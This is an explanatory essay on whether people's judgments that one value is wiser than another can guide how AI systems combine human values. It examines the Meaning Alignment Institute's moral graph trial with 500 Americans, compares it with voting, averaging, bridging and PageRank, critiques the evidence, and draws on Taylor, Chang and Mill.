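# Can people's judgments that one value is wiser than another guide how AI systems combine human values?

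## What does it mean to rank values by judged wisdom?

Ranking by judged wisdom is a method for deciding which human values an AI system should follow. Researchers ask people which of two values is wiser, or whether a person who moved from one value to the other became wiser, then rank the values by the answers. The main detailed example is the moral graph, a network of values that a research organisation called the Meaning Alignment Institute built in a trial with 500 Americans.

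In one scenario in the trial, a parent asks ChatGPT how to make their ten-year-old son behave, because he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. Participants told a chatbot what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and the chatbot turned each answer into a values card, a short list of what a person attends to when choosing by a value. The card "Inspiring Discipline" lists role models, strategies for instilling discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. "Igniting Curiosity" lists signs of genuine interest, moments when someone's eyes light up, and openings to guide them towards a passion. According to Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, participants agreed that where motivation is the issue, moving from discipline to curiosity is a gain in wisdom.

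Klingefjord and colleagues saw no such order between curiosity and a third value, fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moves between those two has turned to a different good, which they call a "shift in focus". They call one value wiser than another in a given context only if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, because the new value makes clear what mattered in the old one or balances it against something else that matters. On this reading, the parent who prized discipline wanted the boy to grow and achieve something, and curiosity serves that end better. One may doubt this, since children have to hand in a good deal of homework that doesn't interest them. That doubt is about whether curiosity can serve the same purpose as discipline, not about which value one likes more.

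### Why developers have to combine values

A company that trains one model for millions of people has to decide how the model will answer the parent, and people disagree about how it should. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers currently make most of the important design choices, and that they combine conflicting preferences implicitly or not at all. Developers are uneasy about this role. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its public framework for how its models should behave, OpenAI writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if the models chose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with the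 framework, and changed the framework in places where the two differed.

Collecting more opinions doesn't settle how to combine them. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators look at two answers and pick the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, and trains the AI to produce high-scoring answers. If the annotators hold different values, the score is a compromise between them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, given unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Answers that nobody much objects to therefore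 rank higher and polarising ones lower, and critics of the rule have long complained that it favours bland answers.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing a rule for combining judgments is itself a moral decision. The choice matters partly because a system can faithfully reflect the majority's values and still impose serious burdens on minorities (*Justice After Identity*, 2026). A rule for ranking values by judged wisdom needs the same scrutiny.

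### How the method differs from voting, averaging and bridging

An invented example shows the difference. Five parents rank three values for the reply about homework. Three put discipline first, family environment second and curiosity last. The other two put family environment first, curiosity second and discipline last.

Discipline wins a majority vote three to two, but family environment wins the Borda count, which here averages the shares of parents who rank a value above each of its rivals. Three of the five parents rank discipline above each rival, so it averages 0.6. Two rank family environment above discipline and all five rank it above curiosity, so it averages 0.7. Curiosity averages 0.2.

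Averaging means looking for the ranking that lies closest to everybody's. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give a general formula for this. Applied to rankings, it selects the ranking r that makes

(Σ d(r, rᵢ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

as small as possible. Here d(r, rᵢ) is the distance between r and person i's ranking, for instance the number of pairs that the two put in opposite order, and p sets how much weight goes to people far from the compromise. With p = 1 the formula minimises total distance, and for the five parents it returns the majority's ranking unchanged, as if the other two had never taken part. Abia Alonso and colleagues warn of exactly this: minority positions have next to no influence. As p goes to infinity, the formula minimises the distance to the person worst served. The result is then family environment, discipline, curiosity, which is one swapped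 pair away from every parent.

Bridging favours items that win approval across groups expected to disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) gives the example of Community Notes on the platform X, which (roughly) shows a note publicly only if people on both sides of the political spectrum rate it helpful. If each of the five parents approves of their top two values, family environment wins because everyone in both camps approves of it, while discipline has no support in the smaller camp and curiosity has none in the larger. Klingefjord and colleagues object that bridging tends to favour vague items. An earlier project that used bridging to write principles for an AI produced, among others, an instruction to choose the response with the most good qualities.

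None of these methods puts curiosity above discipline. A ranking by wisdom could do so with the same five parents, because it is based on which values they judge wiser rather than which they prefer. A mother who would choose discipline tonight may still think that someone who gave it up for curiosity had learned something. If four of the five parents think so, curiosity ranks above discipline, though only two of them prefer it. If they regard curiosity and family environment as separate goods, neither ranks above the other.

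The procedure still involves counting, because researchers draw an edge, an arrow from one value to a wiser one, only when enough participants agree on its direction. The Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, describes the graph as a bridging result "without any bridging math", since it drops any edge that a substantial minority would point the other way. Only the question put to people is new, so one objection to bridging still applies. *Bridging Systems* (2023) points out that a prejudice shared by left and right also bridges them. If nearly everyone holds the same prejudice about what a wise parent does, asking about wisdom will reproduce it.

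### Why its proponents reject the average

Klingefjord and colleagues object to averages and popular votes for two reasons. The first is that an average loses the knowledge of which values work in which contexts, such as living in a city or a small town, or being single or having a family of twelve. The second is that people's values improve with experience, as they come to understand what matters to them, meet new situations and notice things they had overlooked. An average yields "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge" because it discards this learning.

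Suppose a father was strict with his eldest child for years, then found a better approach with his second. Averaging would give his view no more weight than that of any parent who has not been through this. If values are ranked by wisdom, other parents may read his values card and see that it improves on their own, so his experience would count for more than a single vote. Nobody has to decide beforehand that he is an expert. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which set out the design before the trial, makes the same point with a doctor who has an exceptional bedside manner, whose value other people would probably recognise as wiser than what they would have done themselves.

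In *Full-Stack Alignment*, proponents Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) restate their case, arguing that a record of preferences cannot separate moral progress from arbitrary change. When a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, the record shows that preferences changed but not what would justify the change. They suggest that one value improves on another if it repairs an error or omission in it. Some developers have also begun to examine the reasons behind preferences. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) paired contested prompts with written criteria in *CoVal*, an OpenAI prototype, which let a developer inspect why a crowd preferred one answer. The question of wisdom goes further, to whether a person could outgrow one of these reasons.

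Edelman and colleagues are aware of a weakness in the argument. Values also change for the worse, through outside pressure, manipulation or slow drift. A parent who went from discipline to curiosity may have learned something, or may equally have grown tired of arguing. The case against averages therefore holds only as far as people can tell improvement from mere change.

### Three kinds of judgment

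Researchers can put the matter to people in three ways, and the answers are open to different errors.

In a direct comparison, a person sees two values and says which is wiser in a given context. The Meaning Alignment Institute first planned a similar method, in which participants would pick the wise values from a selection and then say whether someone else's value was more comprehensive than their own.

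A transition is a change from living by one value to living by another. In an own-change report, a person describes a transition they made themselves and says it was a gain in wisdom. For example, a mother might say that she used to keep her son at the desk until he finished but now starts from what interests him, and that she understands children better than she did.

The edges of the moral graph come from story judgments, in which a person reads a short story about a fictional character who moves from one value to another and says whether the character became wiser. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the stories. In the one for discipline and curiosity, the narrator sticks to routines and follows role models but ends up exhausted. A chat with a friend about astronomy then leads to hours of happy reading, and the narrator concludes that curiosity brings more enjoyable and lasting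 growth. The story does not mention a parent, a child or homework. Participants read it beside the two values cards and answered yes, no or not sure. The Meaning Alignment Institute stresses that it did not ask which value they liked more. It took "became wiser" as a stand-in for the judgment that the second value is more comprehensive, but Klingefjord and colleagues concede that participants may not have understood "wiser" that way.

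The story reads like a first-person own-change report, but nobody lived through the events it describes. A real own-change report depends on the teller's memory of an earlier self, and the teller has a stake in having improved. Research on how people remember their own past therefore applies to the trial only indirectly, because participants may have drawn on their own history when they judged the narrator's, and because the chatbot that drew up the values cards sometimes asked for personal stories.

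Klingefjord and colleagues worry that a convincing story could sway participants. They suggest that real transition stories from users' conversations might one day replace the generated ones, and they expect this to make the process more legitimate and harder to manipulate. Using real stories would remove the language model's slant but introduce any errors people make about their own lives.

### Reliability, validity, noise and shared bias

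On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes judgment as a form of measurement. A doctor who makes a diagnosis or a judge who sets a prison term places a case on a scale. A wisdom judgment, meaning a person's judgment that one value is wiser than another in a given context, fits this description, so the terms for measurement error apply to it.

Suppose ten relatives each measure a girl's height against a door frame. Their readings differ by a centimetre or so, because the tape slants or the girl slouches. This is noise: error that differs at random between people or occasions and so tends to cancel in an average. Now suppose she has kept her shoes on, with soles three centimetres thick. Every reading is three centimetres too high, and a thousand more relatives would not bring the average down. This is shared bias, error that pushes many people the same way and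 survives averaging. Each reading is the sum of three parts:

reading = true height + shared bias + noise

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it under the same conditions gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what the person measuring wants to know. If relatives measure a girl's height with her shoes on, their measurement is reliable but not valid. Validity also fails when people measure the wrong thing altogether, such as using the girl's height to determine her age. Story judgments run that risk because participants might respond to how appealing a story is. Their answers could then be consistent from week to week and across hundreds of people while revealing little about the values. The relatives can correct their error by measuring the girl without her shoes, but there is no agreed second measure of wisdom to check story judgments against.

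### The claim in four parts

Anyone who proposes to guide an AI system by such a ranking relies on four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. **People can recognise a wiser value.** When they compare discipline with curiosity, they notice whether one really does the other's work better, and do more than respond to the one that sounds kinder.
2. **Their answers repeat.** A participant who says today that the narrator became wiser will say so again next month, given the same story and the same context.
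3. **Their errors are not shared.** Some people may favour curiosity because they hated school and others discipline because they did well there, and such errors can offset each other. But if most Americans have absorbed the idea that following a passion is the enlightened thing to do, 500 of them will make the same mistake and their agreement will look like knowledge.
4. **The ranking method preserves what they know.** The Meaning Alignment Institute imagines that Alice finds Betty's value wiser than her own, while Betty finds Carla's wiser than hers. It suggests counting Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too, on the ground that Alice trusts Betty's judgment in this area. Alice has never compared her value with Carla's, and if she would reject Carla's on seeing it, the ranking credits her with a judgment she does not hold.

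## How does the moral graph turn wisdom judgments into a ranking, and what did its trial show?

The moral graph process starts with a conversation and ends with a score for each value. Klingefjord and colleagues use a language model to interview participants, merge values cards that describe essentially the same value, and write the stories. Participants give their opinions at the start and judge which values are wiser near the end.

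### From a conversation to a values card

Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One was the parent's question about homework. In another, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The researchers chose these questions because they divide people.

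People who try to describe their values tend to give slogans, rules or goals, so the chatbot asks questions to find the values behind them. It can ask what a participant pays attention to in similar choices, or what good thing a rule is meant to protect. It can also ask about a time when the participant lived by the value or, if none comes to mind, what someone they admire would pay attention to. It then has to separate what matters in itself from what only helps to get something done. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant to reconnect with a dear friend. The restaurant has to be open and intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the intimacy reflects something the person cherishes, so only that belongs on a values card. The researchers call the items on a card "attentional policies". Participants could edit their card until they were satisfied, and 97% of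 them ended up with a card.

A transcript in the paper illustrates how much a person's answer can change as the chatbot turns it into a card. A woman who chose the abortion question first wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. After several exchanges, the chatbot offered her a card headed "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She agreed to it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot assured her that the card would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. She objected again, then accepted the card for fellow Christians only.

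Klingefjord and colleagues count this conversation as a success because a more personal value replaced a slogan. But the card contains no restriction to Christians, so it omits the woman's actual view that only one faith deserves support. This matters because the trial was meant to find values for a model that everybody uses.

The software then merged duplicates. Before showing a participant their new card, it compared the card with those already in the pool. It found the nearest matches using embeddings, strings of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and a language model then checked them. Two cards counted as the same value if people following either list would attend to exactly the same things, and if the people behind the cards would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If there was a match, the participant saw the older card and said how well it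 represented them. When the researchers asked afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

This left 85 values, or about six people per value. The pool starts empty, so the first person to express a value sets its wording for everyone who comes later.

### From a story to an edge

Eighty-five values make 3,570 possible pairs, too many for 500 people to compare, so a language model chooses which pairs they see. It first groups values that could be wiser or less wise versions of one another. For a pair within a group, it works out what both values are really about, what someone moving from the first to the second would come to understand, and what happens to each item on the first value's card. In the case of discipline and curiosity, GPT-4 decided that both were about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can drive these more powerfully than discipline alone.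 It then wrote the astronomy story, but participants did not see the reasoning behind it.

The language model therefore proposes both the pair of values and which of the two is wiser, and participants accept the proposal, reject it or say they are not sure. If the model never pairs a value about protecting unborn life with one about a woman's freedom to choose, the graph will contain no disagreement between them.

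Each participant judged three stories, which the software selected for their closeness to the participant's own value. The 500 participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, but the people who judged any one story were mostly those who already cared about something similar, so they were not a cross-section of the 500.

The question participants answered was also looser than the researchers' definition of a wiser value. The definition applies only if people who have learned the wiser value "no longer need to choose by" the other one, but the researchers asked whether the person in the story became wiser. A parent may become wiser by adding curiosity to discipline and still need discipline when an essay is due. The correct answer is then yes, even though the definition is not met. The definition also concerns someone who has learned to live by the new value, while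 a participant may never have lived by either.

The stories make this gap hard to notice. Under the definition, the most important question in the astronomy story is whether curiosity really makes discipline unnecessary. The narrator declares that there was "no need for discipline or force", so a participant who takes this at face value has nothing left to judge on that question. The researchers wrote the stories this way to bring participants closer to the intended meaning of "wiser", but they also gave participants the answer the test was meant to elicit.

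After the judgments comes the rule for drawing an edge. In the 2024 paper it is a simple majority: an edge enters the graph if more than half of the participants agree that the second value is wiser in that context. In its 2023 report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule. Besides dropping edges that a substantial minority would reverse, it dropped those where the answers were too scattered. It measured the scatter by entropy:

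H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of participants who gave answer i. The 2023 report lists four possible answers: wiser, less wise, a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure. H ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2, when all four are equally common. If 51% say "wiser" and the others divide evenly among the remaining three answers, the edge has a majority. But H is about 1.8, close to the maximum, so the stricter rule would probably reject the edge.

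The 2024 paper let participants answer only yes, no or not sure, so a participant who said no may have seen either a loss of wisdom or a mere shift in focus.

### From edges to a ranking

PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, turns the edges into scores. It models a reader who moves through the graph from card to card. At each card, the reader follows an arrow to a wiser value with probability 0.85 (the usual setting for this probability, called the damping factor) and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrow, the reader always jumps to a random card. A value's score is the share of time the reader spends on its card in the long run.

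The Meaning Alignment Institute describes a chain of three values from the trial that can serve as an example. Participants agreed that giving someone a list of diverse viewpoints (B) is less wise than helping them to find mentors or explore the options (A). They also agreed that it is wiser still to help them think critically about the various perspectives (D). If these were the only values in the graph and both edges counted equally, the scores would follow from three equations:

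B = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × D/3

A = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × (B + D/3)

D = 0.15/3 + 0.85 × (A + D/3)

The first term in each line comes from the random jumps. D/3 appears in every line because no arrow leads out of D, so its weight spreads evenly over the three cards. The solution is about 0.18 for B, 0.34 for A and 0.47 for D.

Suppose 40 people judged the step from B to A and only nine judged the step from A to D. Five of the nine are enough for a majority, and D then takes first place, even though the 40 who judged the first step may never have seen it. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a strength and compare it to recruiting for an unusual job. A worldwide vote would produce an average candidate, but if everyone names the best person they know and the recruiter follows the referrals, the search can end with someone few people could have named at the start. They acknowledge that this assumes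 some transitivity, meaning that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B.

The developer chooses how far support should travel along a chain. In the original design, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a setting for this. A low setting would keep the model close to the values people had voted for directly, making it easier to defend as democratic, while a high one would favour values further up the chain. PageRank's damping factor has a similar effect. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.5 shrinks D's lead over A from 0.13 to 0.06.

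PageRank can also rank a value above one that participants judged wiser, because a value's score depends on how many other values lead to it as well as on its position at the end of a chain. If seven values like B all led to A, and only A led to D, then A would finish slightly ahead of D, even though participants had judged D wiser. With six, D would still finish ahead. The number of arrows into A depends on both the participants' answers and how many stories the language model happened to write with A as the destination.

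### How many judgments stand behind an edge?

The researchers recruited the 500 participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid studies, and the median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 edges. Participants got three stories each, so they made at most 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 per edge. The true average must be lower, because some judgments were about stories that never produced an edge.

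Fifteen judgments is a small sample. If participants had answered by tossing a coin, half of all stories would still have won a majority. Twelve or more yeses out of 15 is stronger evidence, because coin-tossing would produce that result less than 2% of the time. Even with 12 yeses, the share of yeses in the wider population the judges came from could be anywhere between roughly 55% and 93%. An edge with that much support probably matches the direction most of that population would choose, while an eight-to-seven majority is almost no evidence of what they would choose.

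The two accounts of the trial also differ in their counts of edges. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute reported 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, and said it had dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction. That leaves 69 at most. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues report 100 edges and say they left out about 4% because of conflicts, whereas two out of 71 is about 3%. The looser majority rule alone cannot explain the difference, because only 71 edges had enough votes to be considered. Perhaps the researchers collected more judgments after the first report, or lowered the number of votes an edge needed. If they lowered it, at least 29 of the 100 edges have fewer votes than the institute first required.

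Klingefjord and colleagues are encouraged by the graph's coherence. It contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows to wiser values leads back to the start, and they ignored its edges when they computed the ranking. But the graph had only 100 edges among 85 values, which left few places for a cycle to form. And if the language model proposed its pairs in a consistent order, participants could have said yes to every story without creating one. The researchers expect cycles mainly where a question comes down to power and one side must lose if the other wins. Their method can't resolve such questions, so they suggest voting or separate models for each side.

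The institute reports many cases in which Republicans and Democrats who had put forward different values agreed that a third value was wiser than either. To confirm this, it searched the data for pairs of one Republican and one Democrat who each judged the third value wiser than their own. The search shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are compared with pairs who did not agree. It also didn't require either person to have compared the third value with the other side's. The agreement concerned only how ChatGPT should talk to the girl, and the two parties still disagreed about abortion.

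### What participants thought of the process

After the trial, participants answered survey questions from one to five, and the researchers counted a four or five as agreement. By this measure, 89.1% felt well represented, 70.3% had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. People who had begun with an ideological statement felt as well represented as the rest.

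For comparison, the researchers ran two deliberations, each with 300 participants, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. One repeated a 2023 project in which Anthropic asked members of the public to help pick rules for a chatbot. The other used the question about abortion. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant survey question.

This is reasonable evidence that people like the process as a whole. On Pol.is they vote on strangers' remarks, while here a chatbot asks about their lives and writes up the answer for their approval, so we would expect them to feel better represented. The wisdom judgments are a separate step, and the comparison does not isolate their effect. A third group, given the same interview followed by an ordinary vote, would have isolated it. Participants also had not used a model that follows the graph. The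 Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

Klingefjord and colleagues also surveyed participants about the ranking itself. They showed each participant their own value with two of its neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. Of the participants, 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position.

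In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers state this result more strongly. They write that they asked people with a less wise value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that 89% did. They cite the question about fairness as the source for this number, but the loser of an election can accept that the count was fair and still believe that the winner is the worse candidate. Participants had also seen only the next value up, which was not necessarily the winner in that part of the graph. Edelman and colleagues later gave a third version of the finding, in which 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair.

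The wording matters because Klingefjord and colleagues build on the stronger version. They cite the survey in support of transitivity, and they infer from people's endorsement of wiser values that humans, or weaker AI systems, could check the moral reasoning of a more advanced system. If nine in ten people had looked at a value that others thought wiser and agreed that it improved on their own, this would be direct evidence that people can recognise wiser values. Accepting a position on a chart is much weaker evidence, since it may express only goodwill towards a process they had enjoyed.

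### Did the values of experienced people rise?

The argument against averaging was that it discards what experienced people have learned, so a test of the moral graph should check whether their values rise in its ranking. Klingefjord and colleagues did this for the abortion scenario, using having had or considered an abortion as a stand-in for expertise. A language model found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned such an experience. These participants expressed 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added edges from more participants, Informed Autonomy rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

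The result rests on one value in one scenario, since the researchers plot only the path of Informed Autonomy. Nearly four in five of the people with relevant experience had expressed a different value. The woman with the card about religious adherence may well have been among the 60, since she told the chatbot that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. Her card finished below "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses conscience and the individual's own relationship with their faith.

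If personal experience makes someone an expert, then experts disagreed here, and the graph ranked some experts' values above others'. The experience they shared cannot explain that ranking. Informed Autonomy may have risen because it was wise, because it appealed to the people who judged the stories, or because the language model wrote several stories that ended with it.

The researchers also tested whether values collected for one scenario would apply in another. In a separate step, each participant saw six values, some from the scenario they had chosen and some from the other two, and selected those that would be wise for ChatGPT to apply in their chosen scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the values they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise.

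That may be right, since a value about careful listening could suit a worried parent as well as a frightened girl. But the figures would look the same if participants had ticked two or three of the six cards without considering whether they fitted the scenario. The software had also picked the six for their resemblance to the participant's own value, so a card from another scenario made the list only if it already looked relevant. If the researchers had included a few plainly unsuitable cards, they could have seen whether people rejected them.

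### Attempts to train a model

A ranking of values is only useful as an alignment target if developers can train a model on it. Klingefjord and colleagues left this training for later, but they describe two ways to do it. In the first, the developer identifies the context of a user's question, looks up the highest-ranked value for that context, and has people or a language model rate how well each possible answer follows that value. In the second, a model writes one answer for each relevant value, and the developer trains a reward model to prefer answers based on values that rank higher in the graph.

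The paper includes a demonstration with an untrained model, in which one of the researchers plays a parent whose child does not want to take Ritalin. Before each reply, a version of GPT-4 looks up suitable values cards and reasons from them. The conversation illustrates how much more specific the cards are than principles such as being supportive and encouraging, but it cannot establish that ordinary users would be better served.

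Another difficulty is that the cards describe what participants themselves would pay attention to. The researchers accept that the best values for an AI may differ from those for a human in the same situation. They give the example of therapy, where an AI's ideal role may not be that of a human therapist. A participant could therefore be right that one value is wiser for a person and still mislead a developer who applies it to an AI.

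When the paper came out, its authors were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger moral graph and expected to learn soon whether users preferred that model. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal, Klingefjord planned a four-to-six-month project that would fine-tune an open model, have crowd workers evaluate it and produce an academic paper. The final report on the grant mentions that other sources had completed the funding, but gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* page lists a similar project as funded and in progress. That project starts from a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", meaning one built from material that a language model generates.

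In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The institute collected and generated questions that were harmful, emotionally heavy or exploratory. It then used a chain of prompts to have a language model reason about the user's situation, pick out the considerations that deserved attention and write a reply that took them into account. The institute trained WiseLLama on these conversations to answer in a similar way and to mark which passages of an answer a particular value had inspired.

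These considerations have the same form as the items on a values card, but the training procedure that the institute describes does not use the wisdom judgments of the 500 Americans. The institute published no paper about the model, and the model card contains no test results. The most important step for the moral graph would be to train one model on people's wisdom judgments and another on their ordinary preferences, then compare the two. No one seems to have done this yet.

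Ambitions for the method have still grown. In their 2025 paper on full-stack alignment, the project of aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them, Edelman and colleagues present the moral graph as an early example of a "thick" model of value, meaning one that specifies what a value is and what would make it better than another, instead of accepting any preference or piece of text. They write that the values it yields are non-ideological and robust to distortion, and that algorithms can use the graph to identify a group's wisest values. They also imagine AI representatives that consult such graphs and negotiate for the public when events move too fast for a vote, such as when a company's AI plans infrastructure that affects millions of people.

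Edelman and colleagues still cite the trial with 500 Americans as their evidence for the moral graph. They describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their open questions include whether the method can work for larger and more diverse populations, and whether values gathered this way can reliably guide AI agents in ways that users would endorse.

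## Why might a judged gain in wisdom count as evidence?

When participants agree that someone who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, curiosity may be the better value for a parent, or the participants may just like it more. Klingefjord and colleagues favour the first explanation. They draw on two philosophers whose work suggests that people can compare values without first agreeing on an ultimate standard of what is good. John Stuart Mill made an older argument that relies on the judgment of people who have tried both alternatives.

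### Correcting an error

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) that reason can settle moral disagreements. He often hears the opposite from students, who assume that winning an argument about abortion would require a consideration that both sides accept and that proves one of them right. Usually neither side can produce one. Taylor replies that a moral argument rarely has to persuade everyone. It can start from what the other person already believes and bring out something they cannot accept once they see it clearly.

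He finds a similar pattern in science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something keeps pushing it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball flies on after it leaves the cannon. Galileo held that a moving body needs no push to keep going, which removes the puzzle and explains why his predecessors got stuck on it. Aristotle's followers had no comparable explanation of Galileo's success. A person can therefore move from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's and understand more, but nobody can plausibly describe the reverse move as a gain.

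Moral change can be simpler. In one of Taylor's examples, a boy called Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings and always feels cheated. He believes, without ever having put it into words, that his family owes him more because he is the eldest. When he realises this, he rejects the idea and begins to behave better. The argument that Pete has grown morally runs as follows:

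1. Pete's old outlook depended on a confused belief that he could not keep once he recognised it.
2. He gave up the outlook because he recognised the belief.
3. A change that removes a confusion, a contradiction or an oversight leaves a person with a better view than before.
4. Therefore Pete's new outlook is better than his old one.

According to Taylor, Pete trusts his new outlook because he knows how he reached it. He doesn't need a theory of what family members owe one another, and he doesn't have to show that the outlook is right before concluding that the change was an improvement. Similarly, someone who sees something odd, rubs their eyes and looks again will trust the second look, even if they still see a pink elephant in the room.

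The third premise is too strong. Suppose a father learns that his son avoids homework because the boy reads badly, and stops calling him lazy. If the father also stops asking him to practise reading, he has corrected one mistake but made another, so he may not be a wiser parent overall.

The conclusion is also too narrow to support a ranking on its own. Taylor addresses such arguments to people who hold the old view, and he says that nothing need follow for anyone who holds a third view. So a case like Pete's supports at most one edge in a moral graph. PageRank ranks all 85 values in the trial against one another, which requires further assumptions.

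### Weighing two values by a third

The father who corrected one mistake and made another raises a question that Ruth Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, tries to answer. How can one option be better overall when each is better in some respect? She imagines a philosophy department that has to choose between two candidates. One is more original and the other is more sensitive to the history of the subject, yet the department may rightly judge that the first is better. Chang thinks that originality counts for more here because both qualities are parts of a larger value, philosophical talent. Her general argument has this form:

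1. One option can be better than another all things considered, even if each is better in some respect.
2. This is possible only if something determines how much each consideration counts in the situation.
3. The considerations cannot determine this by themselves, because their weight varies with what matters in the situation. A purpose such as hiring the best philosopher helps only if there is already a value that makes one philosopher better than another.
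4. Therefore a more comprehensive value, which has the considerations as parts, determines how much each one counts.

Klingefjord and colleagues apply this to cases such as honesty and tact. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether her novel is any good. If he treats honesty and tact as separate demands, he may alternate between bluntness and flattery. If he then learns how to help someone write a better book, he will know which faults to mention now and which can wait. He has good reason to think this new value improves on the other two, because he can use it to judge when each matters.

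Chang herself claims less, only that her view deserves to be taken seriously. Her paper is about comparing options, not about people growing wiser, and she admits that she cannot explain what holds the parts of a value together. Okapal disputes her reasons in *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*. Defenders of the rival view can also insist that considerations simply have the weights they have, much as physical forces interact without a larger force to coordinate them.

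If Chang is right, a suitable comprehensive value exists wherever such overall comparisons are true, though perhaps no one has found it or could write it on a values card. She argues that many of these values have no name. For example, two secretaries in 1950 could agree that one boss behaved worse than another, long before anyone had the term "sexual harassment" for what was wrong with both.

She also offers a test for telling a real comprehensive value from an arbitrary bundle, which is whether people can be wrong about how much each part counts. Someone who has to pick the best of a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi would not know where to start. They could decide that mathematical beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but another person who chose a different number would not be making a mistake.

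One of Chang's examples shows that a comprehensive value need not be a wise one. She suggests that Miss America judges can weigh talent, beauty and poise in a swimsuit against one another because a notion of femininity, which she calls dated, unites them. The judges can argue about the right weights, and a judge can get them wrong, yet people may be better off without the value itself. Similarly, a participant who notices that one values card unites the concerns of two others has learned something about the structure of that value, but still has to ask whether it is a good one.

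Some pairs of values may have no wiser member. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang argues that two things can be comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good, a relation she calls parity. If two values are on a par, a participant should deny that the person in the story became wiser, whichever value the person held first.

### Asking those who have known both

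Mill proposed his test in chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861) to show that some pleasures are better in kind than others. His first premise is that only people who know two pleasures, and can appreciate both, are competent to compare them. His second is that all or almost all such people firmly prefer one, and not because they feel a moral duty to. He concludes that the one they prefer is more desirable. He says no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that fools are more content. The fool may disagree, but knows only one side of the question. Where competent judges differ, Mill treats the majority's verdict as final.

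This supports giving weight to the judgment of a father who has raised one child strictly and another by following her interests. It gives weaker support to the judgments in the trial with 500 Americans, where participants could judge a story without having lived by either value.

Taylor rejects Mill's test because it rests on what experienced people happen to prefer. Some aims matter only because we want them, such as having strawberry ice cream after lunch. But there are other aims we couldn't stop caring about without counting as insensitive or morally perverse. An addict who can't help wanting to smoke hasn't shown that smoking is worthwhile. Likewise, a preference doesn't show that something is worthwhile, even if every experienced person shares it.

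A defender of Mill could answer this objection by asking the experienced father which approach is wiser, rather than which he prefers. Mill's test then becomes a judgment about wisdom, made by people who know both values.

### People who change in opposite directions

Suppose a mother turns from discipline to curiosity in raising her son and says she has learned to see him as he is. Her neighbour follows his daughter's interests until she falls behind at school, then turns to discipline and says he has learned that children need structure. If one of these values is wiser than the other in the same context, one of the parents is mistaken. If equal numbers of parents change in each direction and all report a gain, half of the reports are wrong, and counting them can't show which value is wiser. Similarly, people join and leave religions, and many in each group describe the change as an awakening.

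Mill anticipated part of this difficulty. He knew that many people abandon the higher pleasures for the lower, and he replied that they first lose the ability to enjoy the higher ones, often for lack of time or opportunity. They are therefore no longer competent judges when they choose. This must sometimes be true, but the same argument lets defenders of any value disqualify everyone who has given it up. Mill needs evidence of lost ability other than the choice itself. If a man who has stopped reading novels can still follow and enjoy a difficult one, Mill cannot dismiss his opinion so easily.

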